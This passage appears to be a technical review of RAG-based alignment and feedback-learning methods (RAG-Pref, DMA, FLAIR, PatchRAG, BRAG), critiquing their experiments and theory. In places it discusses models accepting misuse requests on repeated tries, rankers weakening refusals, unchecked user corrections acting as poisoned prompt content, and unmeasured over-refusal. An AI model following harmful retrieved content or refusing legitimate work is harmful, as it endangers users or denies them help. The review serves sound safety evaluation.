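An average refusal rate also doesn't show how often a request gets through when it is repeated. In the 2025 paper, Halloran tried each request ten times and counted how many the model refused every time. With RAG-Pref, Llama-3.1-8B did so for 73.4% of requests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did so for only 19.3%, although its average refusal rate was 64.3%, so about four in five requests got past its refusal at least once. Halloran did not check whether the tool calls achieved anything, so the misuse might not have worked. Halloran warned in 2025 that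 averages greatly overstate security, but the 2026 paper reports only averages.

### The comparison with ordinary RAG

RAG-Pref produced on average 2.8 times as many refusals as a version Halloran calls standard RAG. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused less often with standard RAG than without retrieval.

"Standard RAG" here means RAG-Pref without the dispreferred examples, not answering from a document collection. The prompt tells the model to base its response as closely as possible on the preferred examples, which in the 2025 version all showed legitimate tool use. Without any examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 23.8% of the requests all ten times. With RAG-Pref the figure was 73.4%, which Halloran reports as 40 times the figure for standard RAG, so standard RAG must have been at about 2%. A model told to imitate several examples of helpful tool use will probably help. The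 comparison shows that dispreferred examples can more than offset this effect, but not that RAG-Pref would protect a system that answers from documents.

It is also unclear whether retrieval matters, because Halloran did not test a fixed set of examples, dispreferred examples alone, or a plain instruction to refuse any misuse of the tools. If the same four well-chosen examples, used for every query, worked as well as retrieved ones, an operator could leave out the databases.

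Halloran suggests that a lack of dispreferred examples also explains why An and colleagues found models less safe with retrieval. In this explanation, ordinary RAG retrieves examples of attacks, and the model imitates them because nothing marks them as bad. Neither paper's results fit this. An and colleagues used Wikipedia paragraphs as the documents, and most of the unsafe answers came with harmless paragraphs. In Halloran's experiment, standard RAG retrieved only preferred examples and still lowered refusals in two models. The explanation might apply to a collection that contains many harmful instructions, but neither experiment used one.

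### What the theorem proves

Halloran gives a mathematical argument for the dispreferred examples, based on mutual information. I(Y; Z | X) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows X. Here X is the query, Y the response, and Z_w and Z_l the retrieved examples. The theorem states that both sets together are at least as informative as the preferred set alone:

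I(Y; Z_w, Z_l | X) = I(Y; Z_w | X) + I(Y; Z_l | X, Z_w) ≥ I(Y; Z_w | X)

The equality is the chain rule for mutual information, and the inequality holds because the last term of the sum can't be negative. Halloran calls that term the contrastive information. It is positive if the dispreferred examples supply information about the response that the query and the preferred examples don't. But this condition is equivalent to the term being positive, so the theorem assumes nearly what it concludes. The same proof would work for any other variable in place of Z_l that met this condition.

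The theorem also doesn't establish which way the response changes. Suppose a model given only the preferred examples refuses half the time, so its uncertainty about whether to refuse is 1 bit. If adding the dispreferred examples makes it refuse either 90% or 10% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The information gained is the same in both cases, but the model becomes safer only if it refuses more often.

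Another problem in applying the theorem to the algorithm is that the retriever returns the same examples for the same query while the databases are unchanged. X therefore determines Z_l, and the contrastive information is exactly zero. Adding the examples to the prompt still changes what the model writes, but the inequality doesn't cover comparisons between different prompts, and added text can make a model either more or less certain.

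Halloran also estimated the contrastive information on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two benchmarks of general conversation. The estimate compares how uncertain a model is about its own words with no examples, with preferred examples, and with both preferred and dispreferred examples. On average, the dispreferred examples accounted for 29% of the total reduction in uncertainty on one benchmark and 32% on the other, ranging from 16% to 62% across five versions of Llama-3-8B. A 30% share of the total means about 43% more information than the preferred examples provide alone (0.30 / 0.70), so Halloran understates the gain in describing it as nearly 30% more than standard RAG provides. These figures concern a model's certainty in ordinary conversations and include no refusals of harmful requests.

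These shares give mixed support to Halloran's idea that standard RAG fails for lack of contrastive information. The model with the highest share, 62%, did score lower with standard RAG on AlpacaEval 2, where its length-adjusted score fell from 14.2 to 13.3. But standard RAG also slightly lowered the MT-Bench score of the model with the lowest share on that benchmark, from 5.84 to 5.74.

Results on answer quality are better evidence that the dispreferred examples help. The DPO-trained model won 12.9% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with no examples, 16.8% with preferred examples, and 19.5% with both kinds. OPAD lowered the rate to 5.6%, but Halloran ran it with settings meant for harmlessness, which seem poorly suited to a benchmark of helpfulness.

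### Legitimate requests

The 2026 paper reports no refusal rate on legitimate tool requests, so it's unclear how much of RAG-Pref's improvement comes from refusing more requests of every kind. This omission matters more than usual because RAG-Pref puts examples of bad behaviour into every prompt, and *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* reports that whether a model refuses depends on harmful text in its context as well as on the intent of the query.

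The 2025 paper included 171 legitimate tool requests, and Halloran reports that every model accepted nearly all of them under every method. But Halloran chose the automated judge partly because it labelled all the responses to these same requests as acceptances. The judge also used a second classifier to recheck apparent refusals of legitimate requests and apparent acceptances of misuse. Other judges may have mistaken helpful answers for refusals, as Halloran says they did, but a judge chosen in this way is unlikely to detect much over-refusal. A better test would use requests that resemble misuse, such as an administrator asking which accounts can read a certain file, and have people check the labels.

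### Running costs and the claim to be first

Halloran compared the methods' time and memory use with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on a single GPU. DPO took 13.3 hours to train and 1.4 hours to answer the test requests. RAG-Pref took about 6 seconds to prepare its databases and 1.8 hours to answer. OPAD needed no preparation, but it took 5.4 hours to answer and used about four times as much memory as RAG-Pref. Zhu and colleagues report less overhead for OPAD on other models, with about twice the usual time per token and no extra memory.

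RAG-Pref's advantage over DPO is therefore largest when an operator changes the examples often or has little traffic. Its longer prompts add 0.4 hours to each run through the test requests, so after about 33 runs the added time would equal DPO's training time. RAG-Pref was also better at refusing, which is not included in this comparison.

Halloran (2026) reports being "unaware of previous work exploring online RAG alignment algorithms". "Online" here means steering a frozen model while it answers. If it meant learning from users during deployment, Bai and colleagues' DMA system (2025) would be a counterexample, although RAG-Pref also first appeared in 2025, so DMA may not be earlier. RAR, also from 2025, uses retrieval for safety without training a model, but only to decide whether the model may answer.

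RAG-Pref uses retrieval to align a model, but it does not learn in use. Its databases stayed fixed in both sets of experiments, and user messages and ratings did not change them. Halloran lists the need to retrain against new attacks as a drawback of DPO. With RAG-Pref, an operator could add new examples within seconds, but Halloran did not test how well this works. Buonocore and Parimbelli mention feedback loops as a possible extension of RAR. As tested, both methods need a person to notice the problem and write or generate the new example.

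## Learning document ranking from user feedback

A system can also learn from user feedback which documents to show the generator, without anyone having to write new examples. Dynamic Memory Alignment (DMA) retrains its document ranker whenever it has collected enough feedback. In a trial of several months, it raised the share of sessions that a judge model did not label "dissatisfied" from 62.11% to 77.37%. About nine tenths of the gain remained when the system updated only once a week. The trial didn't measure whether the answers became more or less harmful.

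### Pistis-RAG and its simulated users

*Pistis-RAG* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as DMA, proposed the idea a year earlier. It describes a pipeline that narrows tens of thousands of documents down to a handful in several stages, one of which learns its ranking from three user reactions to an answer. Copying the text counts as strong approval, asking for a new answer as a mild preference for something else, and a dislike as clear disapproval.

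Each reaction applies to the whole list of documents behind the answer. If a user copies an answer written from five documents, the reaction doesn't show which of the five helped, and DMA inherits this problem.

The paper describes learning from live users but tests the method only with simulated feedback. Llama-2-13B-chat answered MMLU exam questions, with five solved questions in the prompt as its "documents". Software treated a correct answer as if the user had copied it, a wrong answer as a request to regenerate, and a missing answer as a dislike. In an early version of the paper, the score rose from 50.0% to 54.65%. Without a later stage that compares several lines of reasoning, it was 52.8%, so the learned ranking alone added 2.8 points. The final version reports a smaller overall gain, from 49.6% to 52.6%.

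These simulated users always know the right answer, whereas a real person may copy a wrong answer that sounds convincing. The simulation also treats a refusal as the worst possible outcome, since a refusal contains no answer. As with DPA-RAG's labels, this would reward documents that weaken refusals if harmful requests got into the data. The design includes a content filter in its last stage, but the experiment didn't test it.

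### DMA's three kinds of feedback

DMA, by Bai and colleagues, trains only the ranking step between a fixed retriever and a fixed generator. The training uses feedback on single documents, whole lists of documents and pairs of answers. The "memory" in DMA's name is the text in the generator's prompt. DMA ran on the assistant of a large telecommunications and cloud company.

At the document level, a user votes a passage up or down. A pointwise scorer f learns to predict the vote y, which is 1 for up and 0 for down:

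L_doc = −(1 / Σ c) · Σ c · [ y · log σ(f(q, d)) + (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(f(q, d))) ]

The weight c, from 0 to 1, is the system's confidence in the vote. If the scorer gives the warehouse's table of incompatible chemicals a score of 1, it predicts an upvote with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 for an upvote and 1.31 for a downvote.

The list level covers reactions to a whole answer, such as copying it or asking for another. The system turns them into one score S for the list and divides the credit by position:

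P_true(j) ∝ exp( S · δ_j )

Here δ_j is a number that shrinks as the position j gets lower in the list. A listwise scorer f_list produces its own distribution, P_pred(j) ∝ exp( f_list(q, d_j) ), and training brings the two together by minimising

L_list = −Σ P_true(j) · log P_pred(j)

Suppose S = 1 and δ = 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for three documents. The targets are then 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. If an employee copies an answer that came entirely from the third document, the first still gets about twice as much credit as the third. Bai and colleagues use this crude rule only as a starting point for the next stage. They also mention weights that correct for users seeing some documents more often than others, but these weights don't appear in the loss.

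For the response level, the generator answers the same question twice, from two different lists D₁ and D₂, and someone prefers one of the answers. A reward model RM learns from these comparisons:

L_rm = −[ y · log σ(Δ) + (1 − y) · log σ(−Δ) ], where Δ = RM(D₁) − RM(D₂)

and y is 1 if the answer from D₁ won. This is the Bradley–Terry model from RLHF, except that it scores a list of documents instead of an answer. In effect, the reward model predicts how much people will like an answer before the generator has written it. Bai and colleagues keep the prompt, the temperature and the random seed the same for both answers, so that the preference reflects the documents and not chance differences in wording.

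### From a reward to a ranking

A reward model can compare lists of documents, but the system still has to find a good list. There are about 1.9 million ways to choose and order five documents out of twenty, which is too many to score one by one. DMA therefore trains a policy that draws lists at random, and training gradually makes better lists more likely to be drawn.

The policy uses the Plackett–Luce model. It draws the first document with a probability proportional to exp(g), where g is the document's score, then draws the second from those that remain, and so on:

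π(order | q) = Π exp( g(q, d_t) ) / Σ exp( g(q, d_u) )

The product runs over the positions t, and each sum covers only the documents not yet placed. The initial scores g come from the listwise scorer.

Suppose the warehouse's retriever has found its storage policy, the table of chemicals and the news report, and that their values of exp(g) are 5, 3 and 2. The probability of the order policy, table, report is

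5/10 · 3/5 · 2/2 = 0.30

and that of table, policy, report is

3/10 · 5/7 · 2/2 ≈ 0.21

If the prompt has room for two documents, it includes the table 67.5% of the time, which is the total probability of the orders that put the table first or second. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to lists with the table, and training doubles the table's value to 6. The order table, policy, report then has a probability of 6/13 · 5/7 ≈ 0.33, and the prompt includes the table 83% of the time.

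The orders are drawn at random because training with a single fixed order could not reveal whether another order gets a higher reward. DMA adjusts the scores with PPO, which was also used to train some of the search agents. Here each drawn order is a single action, and the reward model scores the documents that reach the prompt. The penalty, β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_old ), compares the policy with its previous version, whereas RLHF uses a frozen reference model. The penalty in DMA therefore limits the size of each update but not the total drift over hundreds of updates.

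Live traffic needs a faster ranker than these networks. DMA trains 10,000 small decision trees to imitate them, a step known as distillation. The trees learn to predict

y* = α · σ(f) + (1 − α) · σ(g)

for each document, where α balances the pointwise scorer against the policy. They typically rank a list in under 10 milliseconds.

This formula uses σ(g), which depends on the overall level of the scores. PPO doesn't determine that level, because adding the same constant to every g leaves all the Plackett–Luce probabilities unchanged. If every g in the warehouse example were 5 higher, σ(g) would be above 0.99 for all three documents, and the result would depend almost entirely on the pointwise scorer. An implementation therefore needs to normalise the scores first, which the paper mentions only in passing.

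### One update cycle

An update has five steps:

1. The system collects about 500 new pieces of feedback, leaving out those it has little confidence in.
2. The pointwise and listwise scorers train on the new data.
3. PPO adjusts the ranking policy to the current reward model.
4. The decision trees learn to imitate the result.
5. The new ranker goes through a shadow test, in which it processes real queries without affecting what users see. The operator then releases it gradually.

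The cycle takes about ten minutes on eight A800 GPUs, but a small operator would wait much longer for feedback. If the warehouse assistant received 20 usable reactions a week, it would need 25 weeks to collect enough for one update.

### The trial

Bai and colleagues randomly assigned sessions to DMA or to BGE-Reranker, a general-purpose reranker that stayed fixed throughout. Qwen2-72B generated the answers in both groups. The questions were mostly technical, with 37% about technical support and 10% about security or compliance.

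Few users rate their sessions, so Qwen2-72B also served as the judge, labelling each session satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. The table shows the percentage of sessions labelled satisfied or neutral, both of which count as successes.

| System | Sessions not judged dissatisfied |
|---|---|
| Static reranker | 62.11 |
| DMA | 77.37 |
| DMA without list-level feedback | 65.32 |
| DMA without response-level feedback | 68.70 |
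| DMA without document-level feedback | 73.29 |
| DMA with scores blended directly, no distillation | 72.79 |
| DMA with weekly updates | 76.21 |
| DMA with frequent updates, in the same comparison | 77.54 |

The share of dissatisfied sessions fell by about 40%, from 37.9% to 22.6%. The confidence intervals extend less than half a percentage point either way, so chance can't explain the difference. Intervals this narrow imply at least about 40,000 sessions in each group.

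All three kinds of feedback seem to help, but it's hard to tell how much each contributes. The losses from removing each kind add up to 24.8 points, well over the total gain of 15.3, so the effect of each kind must depend on the others. Removing list-level feedback lost 12 points, but it also meant starting the policy from random scores, which may account for some of the loss. Pre-training on other data might have avoided the bad start.

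### How much speed adds

Weekly updates raised the figure by 14.1 points over the static reranker, to 76.21%, and frequent updates added only 1.33 points more. That smaller gain is probably real, since the confidence intervals don't overlap, and it was larger in weeks when the company released products.

The trial did not compare DMA with a version trained once on user feedback and then frozen, a comparison that would matter more to most operators. BGE-Reranker had not been trained on feedback from this company's users, so any ranker that had might have beaten it. If the frozen version also reached about 76%, the benefit would come almost entirely from training on relevant data rather than from continuous learning. An operator could then test one ranker thoroughly and keep it for months.

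An average over all sessions may understate the value of fast updates, though. If a product manual changes on Monday, a system updated weekly can give outdated answers until its next update, yet the average may barely change if few people ask about that product. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues for measuring how quickly and how well a correction carries over to later queries, which DMA's trial does not do.

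Bai and colleagues also tested DMA on four public question sets, with Llama-2-7B writing the answers. Among five methods, DMA came first on TriviaQA (68.8%, against 67.3% for the next best) and HotpotQA (33.9% against 32.7%), but third on Natural Questions (51.1%, against 52.7% for the best) and WebQSP (67.3% against 70.0%). They attribute this pattern to TriviaQA and HotpotQA being conversational, but both consist of standalone questions. They also conclude that DMA's learning doesn't erode basic abilities, but the results don't establish this because the paper gives no scores for the static reranker, which would show performance before the learning.

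### Whether the judge can be trusted

A model that both writes and judges answers may favour its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank their own and one another's answers to medical questions, and every model favoured its own. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

This bias matters less here because Qwen2-72B wrote the answers in both groups, so a preference for its own writing would raise both figures. DMA also learned from users' reactions rather than the judge's labels, which gave it little opportunity to exploit the judge's biases. The one possible exception is the weight α. One passage of the paper mentions using session-level summaries to set it, while another describes them as "evaluation only". Even if the summaries were used, setting a single number could leak only a little information about the judge's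 preferences into DMA.

A more serious question is whether any outside judge can tell if a user was satisfied. Bai and colleagues answer that their judge's labels agreed with human annotations at a Cohen's kappa of 0.962, close to the maximum of 1. That is extraordinarily high for satisfaction, on which people often disagree with each other:

- Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, had three people rate each search conversation. Even with only two grades, their kappa was 0.17, and it reached 0.99 only after they had discussed their disagreements. With four grades, their initial median rating matched the user's own in 62% of conversations.
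- In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people compared pairs of dialogues and chose the more satisfying one. The kappa was 0.19 between two people and 0.34 between people and model judges.
- Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, asked four model judges to predict which outputs of a research assistant its 21 users had liked. None beat the simple strategy of always guessing the more common answer. This was a hard test, because it matched each disliked output with a similar one that the user had liked.

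Technical support may be easier to judge, since the problem often either goes away or doesn't. Bai and colleagues also kept only the judge's high-confidence labels. If they measured agreement on those, they had already excluded the difficult sessions. The paper doesn't report how many sessions people labelled or whether the annotators saw the low-confidence ones. The annotators were presumably not the users, so even perfect agreement with them would not close the gap that Chu and colleagues found.

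Users' later behaviour is a useful check on a judge. *R3A* (2025) reports that Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, tested a new reranker on 10% of its traffic for a week, and the rate at which people searched again fell by 1.03%. A second search is also an imperfect sign of dissatisfaction, since a good answer can prompt further questions, but it comes from the user. Bai and colleagues had similar data, because DMA collects copies, regenerations and votes, but they don't report any of these by group. A gain of 15 points under the same judge and generator is probably not all an artefact, though it remains uncertain how much happier the users were.

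### What DMA aligns

Unlike Halloran's RAG-Pref, DMA is online in the sense that it learns during deployment. One user's reactions change the documents used to answer another user, perhaps within minutes. DMA learns in batches, whereas the method in *Online-Optimized RAG for Tool Use and Function Calling* (2025) updates after each interaction.

DMA aligns the order of the documents and never changes the generator. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't make much use of feedback about an answer's style or reasoning. It also can't teach the generator to refuse a request, and its losses include no term for harm.

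A generator's safety can change even when its weights are frozen, because its refusals depend on what is in the prompt, and DMA changes that with every update. Given the AgentREVEAL results, a ranker could make answers more harmful if it learned to put pages that enable a harmful act above pages that discourage it. It could also make answers less harmful if users preferred pages with clear warnings.

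For a telecommunications company's support documents, the effect in either direction is probably small, because the ranker can only reorder what the collection contains. Security questions are the most likely exception, because a page that explains an attack to an administrator also explains it to an attacker. Bai and colleagues do not report a harmful rate or over-refusal for either group, and satisfaction does not measure these.

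The shadow test would be a convenient place to check whether a new ranker changes what the generator refuses. Before each release, an operator could run a fixed set of harmful requests, and legitimate ones on the same topics, through the old and new rankers and compare the generator's answers. The paper describes its shadow tests as protection against regressions but doesn't mention testing refusals.

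## Updating embeddings and correction memories during use

DMA learns from feedback in batches, but other methods can learn from a single failed tool call, rating or corrected answer. Four recent ones improved retrieval or answers in tests, mostly for questions similar to those that had already received feedback. The tests did not measure rates of harmful answers or over-refusal.

### Moving a tool's embedding after every call

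An assistant with many tools can pick one the way a retriever picks documents, by comparing the request's embedding with the embedding of each tool's description. If a description is vague, the right tool may rank too low. The algorithm in *Online-Optimized RAG for Tool Use and Function Calling* corrects this by adjusting the tools' embeddings while people use the system. It does not change the model that embeds the requests, since other applications may share it.

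For a query with embedding q, the algorithm draws tool i with probability

p_i = exp( q · θ_i ) / Σ exp( q · θ_j )

where θ_i is the embedding of tool i and the sum runs over all the tools. It then observes only whether the chosen tool solved the task. This is bandit feedback, which covers the option tried and reveals nothing about the alternatives. The analysis assumes that each query has exactly one right tool, so a success identifies it, while a failure rules out just one candidate.

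After the call, the algorithm updates every tool:

θ_i ← θ_i − η · ( p_i − h_i / p_i ) · q

Here η is the learning rate, and h_i is 1 if the system chose tool i and it worked, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p_i, known as importance weighting, makes a success count for more if the tool was unlikely to be chosen, which compensates for how rarely the system tries such tools.

Suppose an employee asks the warehouse assistant whether bleach can go next to an ammonia cleaner, and the right tool looks up safety sheets. With η = 0.1 and a query vector of length 1, one call could change the probabilities as follows (the starting values are invented):

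| Tool | Before | After the safety-sheet lookup works | After the stock search fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock search | 0.500 | 0.441 | 0.494 |
| Safety-sheet lookup | 0.300 | 0.377 | 0.302 |
| Purchase order | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.204 |

When the lookup works, its score q · θ rises by 0.1 · (1/0.3 − 0.3) ≈ 0.30, and the other two scores fall slightly. When the stock search fails, all three scores fall in proportion to their probabilities. The update would be the same if the purchase-order tool had failed instead, so the system learns very little from a failure. A failure can even lower the right tool's score the most, if that tool was already the most probable.

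Over many draws these errors cancel out. The average coefficient for the right tool is

0.3 · (0.3 − 1/0.3) + 0.7 · 0.3 = −0.7

which equals 0.3 − 1, the coefficient the system would use if someone had told it the right answer. A cheaper variant updates only the chosen tool and has the same average.

The theoretical guarantee concerns regret. The loss on a query is −log of the right tool's probability, and regret is the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed set of embeddings, chosen with hindsight. With a suitable learning rate, the expected regret after T queries is at most

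√( D · Q · (1 − m) · (1 + 2m) · T / m )

where D limits the squared distance between the initial and best embeddings, Q limits the squared length of a query vector, and m is a probability that the right tool never falls below. The average regret per query therefore shrinks towards zero, and quadrupling the number of queries halves the bound.

The assumption about m is the weak point, because nothing in the algorithm enforces it. The bound is about 16 times as large for m = 0.001 as for m = 0.3. If all the vectors have length 1, the selection formula can't give any of 1,000 tools a probability above about 0.7%, so a system that followed it literally would usually pick a wrong tool. The paper presents the method as learning without sacrificing current users' experience, but with a large catalogue that would require sharpening the probabilities or adding a reranker. A reranker sped up learning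 in one experiment because it produced more successes. However, with a reranker, p_i is no longer the probability that the system chooses tool i, so the cancellation above no longer holds.

The guarantee is also of little use when tools change, since it compares the system with one fixed set of embeddings. In the experiments, the learning rate was divided by the square root of the number of updates, so the 10,000th update had a hundredth of the initial rate. *RATED* (2026) instead keeps the embeddings fixed, learns a separate predictor of success for each tool, and gives older outcomes less weight, so a tool that starts to fail drops in the ranking sooner.

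The measured gains depend on how often the system processes each query. Recall@10 is the share of the right tools or documents that appear in the top ten results. Across two embedding models and five datasets, it rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points when the system processed each query several times. When the system processed each query only once, as it mostly would in real use, the average gain was 1.4 points, although better-tuned settings might have raised this. In a separate test on questions that need several documents, answer accuracy rose from 55% to 68%.

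### Reusing ratings for similar questions

User ratings are scarce, so *FLAIR* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies each one to similar later questions as well. The paper reports that users gave feedback on only 2.4% of their use of one Microsoft assistant and 4.4% of another. FLAIR runs in Copilot DECO, an assistant that thousands of Microsoft engineers use.

FLAIR stores each rating as a triplet (q, d, s) without changing the embeddings. Here q is a past question, d is a document that the answer used, and s is a signal from −1 (useless) to +1 (useful). Because ratings are scarce, a language model also writes questions that each chunk can answer, and FLAIR stores these with s = +1.

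When a new question u arrives, FLAIR compares it with the stored questions:

c(u, q) = 1 / ( 2 − cos(u, q) )

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. FLAIR ignores any stored question for which c is below a threshold T. A document's vote is the average of c · s over the remaining ones. Suppose the warehouse's table of incompatible chemicals has an upvote (s = 1) from a past question with cosine 0.9 and a mild downvote (s = −0.5) from one with cosine 0.8. Its vote is

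( 0.909 · 1 − 0.833 · 0.5 ) / 2 ≈ 0.25

With T = 0.75, a rating counts only if its question has a cosine similarity of at least 0.67 with the new one. In tests on real questions unlike any earlier ones, thresholds of 0.65 or less changed the retrieved documents much more than higher thresholds did, because the formula gives c = 0.5 even to two questions with a cosine similarity of zero.

FLAIR discards documents with a negative average vote, and if too few remain, it retrieves more and repeats the process. It ranks the remaining documents by average vote and uses relevance only to break ties, so one upvote can put a document ahead of every unrated one, however relevant those are. Because votes are averaged, a single upvote counts as much as a hundred. Ratings also apply to whole documents, so one downvote on an answer drawn from a single page of a long manual can remove the entire manual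 from the results for similar questions.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 6,000 queries, two thirds of them repeats, with automatic ratings based on whether the retriever had found the right document. The table shows how often that document was in the top three.

| Stored signals | Repeated questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Ratings | 72.7% | 39.8% |
| Generated questions | 58.4% | 59.6% |
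| Both | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Ratings helped greatly when a question was repeated but did not help with new questions, where the generated questions produced nearly all of the gain. Ratings did better when measured by recall over the longer list of retrieved documents, which rose from 61.0% to 72.6% on new questions, possibly because FLAIR replaces the documents it discards with others from further down the ranking.

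The headline gains of 22% on seen questions and 10% on unseen ones seem to use different comparisons. The 22% matches the percentage-point difference from the system with no signals, and the 10% matches the relative gain over using generated questions alone.

FLAIR's tests on past queries from Microsoft's engineers are partly circular, because the documents counted as correct for well-rated questions were the ones behind the well-rated answers, which the stored ratings already favoured. When Zhang and colleagues replayed these questions, recall in the top three rose from 62% to 100% for one assistant and from 56% to 99% for the other. For badly rated questions, FLAIR retrieved almost entirely different documents, but nobody knew whether these were better. The results for unrated questions that resembled a well-rated one are more informative, and recall improved for these too, most of all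 at the 0.75 threshold. Unlike DMA's evaluation, FLAIR's did not include a live comparison between groups of users.

### PatchRAG and the delay before a correction works

Ratings tell a system which documents to prefer, but a user who knows the right answer can simply supply it. A system that needs retraining will then repeat the mistake until the new version is ready. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes two measures for this situation:

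- Correction lag is the time from the feedback until the system consistently reflects it in answers to related questions.
- Post-feedback performance is the accuracy on those questions once the feedback has taken effect.

A system that memorised only the exact wording of a correction would have a short lag but poor post-feedback performance. The experiments use a simpler version of lag, the time until the updated system can take questions. This is easy to measure but doesn't show that the mistake is fixed.

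The paper's own method, PatchRAG, trains nothing. It stores each correction as a question q_i, a corrected answer a_i and the supporting evidence c_i. For a new question q, each correction gets the score

S_i(q) = λ · sim(q, q_i) + (1 − λ) · sim(q, c_i)

where sim is cosine similarity and λ = 0.5. The first term finds people who asked the same thing, even if the evidence uses different words. The second keeps the match tied to the subject matter. The best-scoring corrections go into the prompt as solved examples, alongside the retrieved documents, so a correction can affect the very next answer.

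The idea of storing users' corrections and retrieving them for later questions is older than PatchRAG. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes systems from 2022 that did this. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a newer, related method in which agents save lessons from past customer interactions, extend incomplete lessons, and report which retrieved lessons were relevant.

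With Llama-3-8B, PatchRAG's average score on three question sets rose from 52.6 to 62.3 after the corrections arrived. The score of RAFT, which fine-tunes the generator to answer from a mixture of useful and distracting documents, rose from 52.5 to 57.3. Cutting the training of such methods to as little as 5% of the usual steps shortened the lag but sharply reduced accuracy, a trade-off that PatchRAG avoided.

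However, the test favors a memory, because PatchRAG's memory held an answer to a paraphrase of each test question. GPT-4 created these corrections by paraphrasing the test questions and answering the paraphrases from the relevant evidence. The experiment shows that PatchRAG can find and reuse a correction, but not that the correction helps with other questions that depend on the same fact. Even rewording the questions made keyword search less useful, as the corrections added only 1.3 points with BM25 as the retriever, compared with 9.7 with a dense retriever.

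The trade-off may also matter less in practice than the paper suggests. Retraining takes time, but DMA kept most of its gain with only weekly updates. An operator could also use a correction memory until the next retraining.

Users' corrections may also be wrong or incomplete, so the researchers repeated the test with worse feedback. In all but the first row of the table, the system also had to retrieve the evidence for each correction itself.

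| Corrections for the test questions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| All with the intended answer | 49.2 | 81.6 | 52.5 |
| 25% with wrong answers | 48.7 | 81.0 | 49.9 |
| 50% with wrong answers | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| 75% with wrong answers | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| No answer supplied | 33.2 | 77.2 | 37.1 |
| A right and a wrong answer for each | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 |

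PatchRAG still performs well when a quarter of the corrections are wrong. When half are wrong, its HotpotQA score is lower than it was without any corrections. Entries without an answer, roughly what a complaint alone would provide, lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. PatchRAG does not check corrections before using them, so deliberately harmful ones would also enter the prompt.

### BRAG and feedback that goes out of date

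Correct feedback can become misleading over time. If the warehouse replaces its storage policy, years of upvotes may still favour the old version. *BRAG* (Movellan, Bilkhu and colleagues, 2026), a method developed at Apple, gradually reduces the influence of old feedback.

BRAG keeps a belief about each chunk's utility, the probability that a query is asking for the information in that chunk. The belief consists of an expected value e and a number n, which measures how much evidence supports it. Without new evidence, the belief drifts each day towards a low resting value:

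e ← a · e + (1 − a) · 0.12

1/n ← a² / n + (1 − a²) / 20

With a = 2^(−1/90), the distance between e and 0.12 halves every 90 days. When a judge confirms that a retrieved chunk contained the answer, BRAG updates the belief:

e ← ( e · n + 1 ) / ( n + 1 ), and n ← n + 1

A new chunk starts with e = 0.85 and n = 10. After 90 days without use, it has e = 0.485 and n = 16. One confirmed use then raises e only to 0.515, because the old estimate has 16 times the weight of the new observation. FLAIR's average has no equivalent of n.

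BRAG also gives each chunk two adjustable embeddings, called keys, which move towards the queries that the chunk has answered. The original embedding counts as one extra query, which keeps a chunk with little feedback close to its starting point. For a chunk with a single key k, the ranking score would be

e / (1 − e) · exp( 13 · q · k )

A new chunk has odds, e / (1 − e), of 5.67, while the chunk left unused for 90 days has odds of 0.94. The new chunk therefore ranks higher unless the old one's similarity to the query is at least 0.14 greater. The new chunk gets this advantage from its starting value, without any evidence that its text is useful.

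The table shows how often a chunk with the current answer was in the top five on two public benchmarks of long-term memory, LongMemEval-M and PersonaMem-v2. BRAG+ adds two repairs. It applies what it has learned only to queries close to a chunk's learned keys, and it uses a language model to transfer an outdated chunk's keys and utility to its replacement.

| Situation | Plain search | Keys only | BRAG | BRAG+ |
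|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked before, LongMemEval-M | 69.7% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Question asked before, PersonaMem-v2 | 42.6% | 65.9% | 65.8% | 65.0% |
| Question never asked, PersonaMem-v2 | 44.4% | 36.5% | 32.0% | 42.4% |
| New fact replaces old one, LongMemEval-M | 71.1% | 71.1% | 86.0% | 85.1% |
| User asks to forget a preference, PersonaMem-v2 | 67.3% | 66.9% | 80.1% | 85.0% |

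The fading beliefs made no difference on repeated questions, where much simpler methods did just as well. They helped find the new chunk when something had changed, but BRAG ranked the new fact above the old one in only 55.7% of cases, and the request to forget above the old preference in 56.7%. BRAG+ raised the first figure to 84.3% but not the second, which was 54.0%.

BRAG also made never-asked questions harder to answer. On PersonaMem-v2, recall for these questions fell by 12 points and answer accuracy by 7.8 points. BRAG+ recovered most of the lost recall. Across all tested questions, answer accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.2% on LongMemEval-M and from 45.7% to 55.3% on PersonaMem-v2.

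BRAG improved most on one person's nine months of conversations with an AI agent, split into 20,640 chunks. After 44 simulated days of feedback, it ranked the right chunk first for 96.9% of held-out questions, up from 43.8%. Moving the keys alone achieved 94.2%. For each held-out question, BRAG could already have learned from four others about the same chunk. The agent had also written most of the questions, so they may resemble each other more than a person's would. On chunks with no feedback, recall in the top five changed little, from 66.9% to 66.1%.

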